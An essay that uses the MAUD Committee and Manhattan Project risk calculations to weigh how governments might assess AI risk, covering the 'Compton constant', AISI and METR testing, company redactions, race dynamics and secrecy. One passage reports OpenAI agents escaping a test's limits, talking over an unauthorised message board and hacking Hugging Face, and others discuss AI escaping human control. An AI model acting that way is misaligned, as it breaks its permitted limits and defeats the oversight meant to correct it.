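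Only one of the five problems in Mitre's testimony resembles what MAUD assessed. It is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to respond in kind. The other four are a shift in the balance of power between countries, help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons, AI that acts outside human control, and the instability of the race to develop AI. These depend on what large numbers of people decide to do, or on behaviour that nobody intended. The House of Lords Library reports that experts have identified theoretical ways humans could lose control of AI, but that the likelihood and impact are uncertain.

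Frisch and Peierls also had to judge whether Germany would build a bomb, which they couldn't calculate from physics. Even their memorandum is therefore a much more encouraging precedent for estimating feasibility than for estimating risk.

Feasibility estimates and risk estimates also call for opposite kinds of caution. Ord recounts that Szilard and Enrico Fermi disagreed in 1939 over whether to keep the idea of a chain reaction secret. Both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, as a careful scientist does with a surprising result, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions. Ord saw the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers thought it conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, and safety experts thought it conservative to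 assume that it would be faster. Using a cautious feasibility estimate as a risk estimate will make the danger look smaller or further off than it may be.

### The calculation about the atmosphere

One calculation from the American project comes closer to what people fear from AI, because it concerned an accident. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. He wondered whether the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea fuse and release energy, and whether the reaction might then spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran Los Alamos, told Arthur Compton about this. Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run such a risk. The group immediately did more calculations and concluded that a runaway reaction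 was impossible and had looked possible only because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic.

Ord is glad that the scientists checked but isn't satisfied with how they did it. Wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review, and they had strong reasons to want the answer they got. He also describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954. The Los Alamos scientists expected five megatons because they assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. They made this mistake despite knowing far more about fusion than Teller's group had in 1942. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the earlier calculation needed to be below 1 per cent, and doubts that it was.

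Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, wants AI companies to follow Compton's example. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark and three students proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark said his own calculations gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. For comparison, the article cites a 1959 interview in which Compton told the writer Pearl Buck that the odds of a runaway reaction had come out at slightly less than one in three million. (Buck's own article has three in a million, as the limit above which Compton would have stopped.)

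Compton's figure is an unreliable model for estimating AI risk, whichever version is right. The physics could show whether burning air would release energy faster than it lost it, and by what margin. Turning that result into a probability also requires judging how likely the calculation is to be wrong, and after Castle Bravo it is hard to believe that anyone should have put that chance as low as one in three million.

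A bigger problem with Tegmark's figure is that well-informed people disagree about what should go into it. Physicists can agree on the rate at which hot gas loses energy, but a Compton constant depends on what "all-powerful" means, and an AI that people could reliably contain would hardly count as all-powerful. It also depends on whether such a system would try to escape and how good human safeguards will be when it is built. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, quotes Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, who doesn't see how superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Nielsen finds it too glib to attribute such disagreements to self-interest.

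Tegmark hopes that several companies will calculate the constant and reach a consensus, which would create the political will for global safety rules. If they all started from similar assumptions, though, their agreement would be weak evidence that the assumptions were true. The exercise might still be worthwhile, because a company that had to publish a number would also have to publish its assumptions, which others could challenge. But the *Singapore Consensus*, which Tegmark helped to produce around the same time, lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a subject for research, which better describes its current state.

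Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, draws a different conclusion from the same episode in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He writes that the scientists of the 1940s calculated the danger, found it negligible and went ahead, whereas leading AI scientists now warn that they have no means in sight of controlling systems more intelligent than people. The lack of a reassuring calculation doesn't show that the risk is high. But Compton wanted Teller to show that the air wouldn't burn, not that it would, and the physicists could give him an answer because they knew which reactions to look at. Browne has signed a call to apply much the same rule to superintelligence, prohibiting it until there is a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. Nobody yet knows how to set up the calculation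 this would require.

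## Whether governments could assess AI through a similar committee

The MAUD Committee spent much of its time finding out which of the memorandum's guesses were wrong. A government could set up a committee to check claims about AI in the same way, even without a formula for AI harm. The committee would need a question that tests can answer, people able to run the tests, access to the models and the companies' records, independence from those companies, and a way to report to someone who can act on the result.

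Testers can find out whether a particular model, given a week and an internet connection, could break into a power company's control systems by building a copy of the systems and letting the model try. The question "Is AI dangerous?" is too vague to test. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than 60 specialists held by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945. Participants stressed that debate becomes unproductive when people treat "AI" as a single thing.

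### Judging the experts

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. One draft reply proposed a committee that would work in private, study the opportunities and risks of AI, and advise on future policy. The draft's sensible rationale was that experts disagree so widely about AI that a government should work hard to find out who is right. Its precedent was the uranium committee that Roosevelt set up after Einstein's letter. This was an unfortunate choice, because Briggs, the committee's chairman, later locked the British findings in his safe.

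Whoever received such a committee's advice would have much the same problem as Vannevar Bush in 1941. The people telling Bush that the bomb mattered were largely physicists who wanted him to fund their work. They could have been right about the physics and still too optimistic about how practical a bomb was. Normally he would have asked disinterested experts, but fission had been discovered less than three years earlier and there were hardly any. The engineers he brought in wouldn't give an estimate. In hindsight he should have moved sooner, but given what he knew, it was reasonable to wait for some fairly cheap experiments.

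Today, the companies telling an official in Bush's position that AGI is near want investment and electricity, and the researchers warning that it is dangerous often want grants to study the danger. These interests don't make the claims false, but the official can't easily judge how much to discount the claims because of them. Independent experts are also scarce. According to the first progress report of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the government department responsible for AI employed just one frontier AI researcher in June 2023.

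Experts also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023. Three years later he accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The MAUD Committee wasn't wholly independent either, since it put Frisch and Peierls on its technical subcommittee, but neither man worked for a company with a product to sell.

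Experiments help because an official can look at a result instead of weighing experts' reputations. Some of the most persuasive results have been accidental. Onwurah's letter describes how several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test in July 2026. They communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. After that, nobody had to take an expert's word that agents could do such things. A reassuring result proves much less, because a model that behaves well in a hundred tests may misbehave in the next one, and its successor may behave differently.

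*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a simulated crisis in which people had to judge such claims. RAND ran the exercise six times, with participants recommending a course of action to the American president. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support. Participants had to decide how far to believe both claims, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. Like Bush's physicists, the company had the evidence and wanted the money. Six discussions are weak evidence of what a president would do, but it would clearly be too late to start recruiting testers after a company had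 asked for support.

### The AI Security Institute and METR

Britain already has something close to a MAUD Committee for AI in the AI Security Institute (AISI), which began as the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government wanted the Taskforce to test models as a neutral third party, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". Within 11 weeks, the Taskforce had assembled researchers with more than 50 years of experience between them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release.

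AISI's weakness is that it can't legally compel a company to share a model, so it relies on goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

Goodwill from the companies may not be enough. In June 2026 President Trump imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which restricted British access for three weeks. Coleman and Lawrence note in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that the controls cut off even AISI, which had been one of a handful of organisations to receive one of the models before release. James Chadwick, by contrast, got the decisive measurement he needed from Americans. In October the British government proposed a power to inspect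 AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. That power might work on a reluctant company, but it would do little if the American government were unwilling to allow access.

AISI can reach someone in power. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI, and he wants a G20 deal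 on AI in 2027. Churchill responded to Cherwell's advice about as quickly, but he could order the next step himself. Burnham has to persuade other countries, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models.

In 2026, METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, had unusually close access to Anthropic's internal evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them.

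METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a respectable reason if fast progress is itself dangerous, but a company protecting its commercial secrets would say the same, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

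METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, though they can't check it. Seeing everything wouldn't have settled the matter, because METR found much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations.

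The public and private versions can differ significantly. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. The two versions are compatible, but a minister who read only the public one would have been less worried.

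Companies don't always redact so much. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. Access on those terms is therefore possible, but for now each company decides whether to grant it.

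### One report or many

The MAUD Committee's evidence came mostly from universities, many of them working under government contract, and ministers could ask to see it. The American government, by contrast, is not the main builder of AI, so it can't rely on central secrecy or direct control. Several participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion thought that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project hides this difference.

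Experts now also argue in public, whereas Blackett dissented from the MAUD report in secret. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records witnesses disagreeing about AI in September 2023. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the AI taskforce, thought language models were underhyped, because the computing power behind them had grown 100-million-fold in a decade. Ben Brooks, of the AI company Stability AI, said that the focus on ever larger models overlooked other trends. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, was uncomfortable with the term "artificial intelligence". Open argument makes it harder for a committee to hide a mistake, but it also means that a politician who dislikes the committee's findings can always cite an expert who disagrees with them.

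A similar committee would also have to assess AI models that changed as it worked, whereas the critical mass of uranium-235 stayed the same while the MAUD Committee was trying to measure it. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament as AI minister that AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well above that trend. The MAUD Committee took 15 months from its first meeting to its reports. At the rate AISI found, the latest models at the end of a 15-month assessment could complete tasks eight times as long as the latest models could at the start.

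Some questions still suit a single report. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) calls for the president of the European Commission to request one on how Europe should prepare for AGI, drawing on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. It would cover, for example, how Europe could benefit economically from AGI while remaining sovereign, and the answer shouldn't change every few months. But a description of what the models can do quickly goes out of date. The paper uses evidence collected up to November 2025, and by METR's main measure, Anthropic's models have since made progress that would have taken about two years at the earlier rate.

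METR has already had to assess Anthropic repeatedly. METR (2026) found in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

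An AI committee would therefore have to be permanent and repeat the same tests, so that people could compare the results over time. Being permanent would make it harder for the committee to stay independent. The MAUD Committee could report and disband, but a permanent body that relies on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with the companies it criticises.

### Whether the assessment would speed up a race

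MAUD is an awkward model for anyone who wants AI to be safe, because its finding led to the building of the weapon.

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that the scientists who pushed for the bomb were mistaken about Germany, which decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. Its leaders expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the workers and materials elsewhere. Heisenberg also couldn't guarantee that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Belfield thinks the main effect of the scientists' advocacy was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. People worried about AI safety could make the same mistake if they came to believe in an "AGI gap" and backed a crash programme costing about $84 billion a year against a rival that wasn't racing.

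One reader objected that this was hindsight. Nobody in London or Washington could have known in 1941 what Germany would decide in 1942, and a Nazi government could have ended up with the only atomic bombs in the world. Belfield largely accepts this and says the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew. Continuing the work after the reason for it had gone is harder to excuse. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned in autumn 1944 that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and resigned. He was the only scientist to do so, and the threat of deportation kept him from telling the others why.

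Another reader pointed out that a few mistaken races don't prove a general tendency. Belfield agrees, and notes that the Americans made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union, which built a bomb in far less than the decade they had expected.

Belfield advises scientists to confirm that a race exists before joining it. This is good advice, but it might not have changed the MAUD Committee's recommendation, because the committee thought the bomb worth having even if the war ended first. A government that believes this can justify its own programme without evidence of a German one.

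An AI assessment could hardly start the race, since companies are already spending more than $400 billion on data centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But it could persuade governments to join it or to drop precautions. In the RAND exercise, participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China, even if America lost some of its lead.

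A single finding about AI can support opposite policies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR's estimate led many people to expect faster progress, and discusses stopping the laboratories as one response. A defence ministry could instead treat the estimate as a reason to develop AI faster.

The committee's choice of question would make some difference to how a government responds. If a committee asks whether AGI can be built and how soon, as MAUD did about the bomb, a positive answer sounds like encouragement to build it. If it asks whether anyone can control a system more capable than today's, the answer may be a reason to wait. AISI's letter to Burnham was closer to the second kind of assessment. Even then, a government might decide to build such a system first because it thinks its rivals would be less careful.

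### What to keep secret

A committee could try to avoid encouraging a race by working in private, as the draft reply to the White House suggested. Some of its findings should stay secret, such as a working method for breaking into a power grid. Keeping the overall conclusion secret would be harder and probably less useful. Moscow had a summary of the MAUD report within about two months, while the British and American publics knew nothing about it. According to Hatz, Ord infers from the Soviet spying that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. Developers therefore shouldn't put off safety work in the hope that a secret lead will give them time for it.

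Secrecy can also do damage. In a study cited by Hatz of the failed 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can severely harm an organisation's deliberations and undermine the trust that cooperation requires. An AI committee could limit the damage by publishing its question, its conclusion and any dissent, and withholding only the technical details that would help someone cause harm or speed up a rival. METR's terms with Anthropic partly follow this approach. Someone accountable to the public should also be able to see what the company removed, but no British law guarantees this.

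MAUD can still offer lessons for AI despite these differences. Hatz finds in her review that nuclear history can give people language for describing a situation, warn them about what failed, or make an ambitious proposal easier to take seriously, even if the two technologies are not closely alike. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful too. One of the review's examples of a warning is the 1946 plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A proposal that locks in one country's lead in AI is likewise unlikely to look fair to its rivals. The MAUD report can also serve as a warning, because the committee tested the memorandum's physics but left out the doubt expressed there about whether Britain should ever use the bomb.
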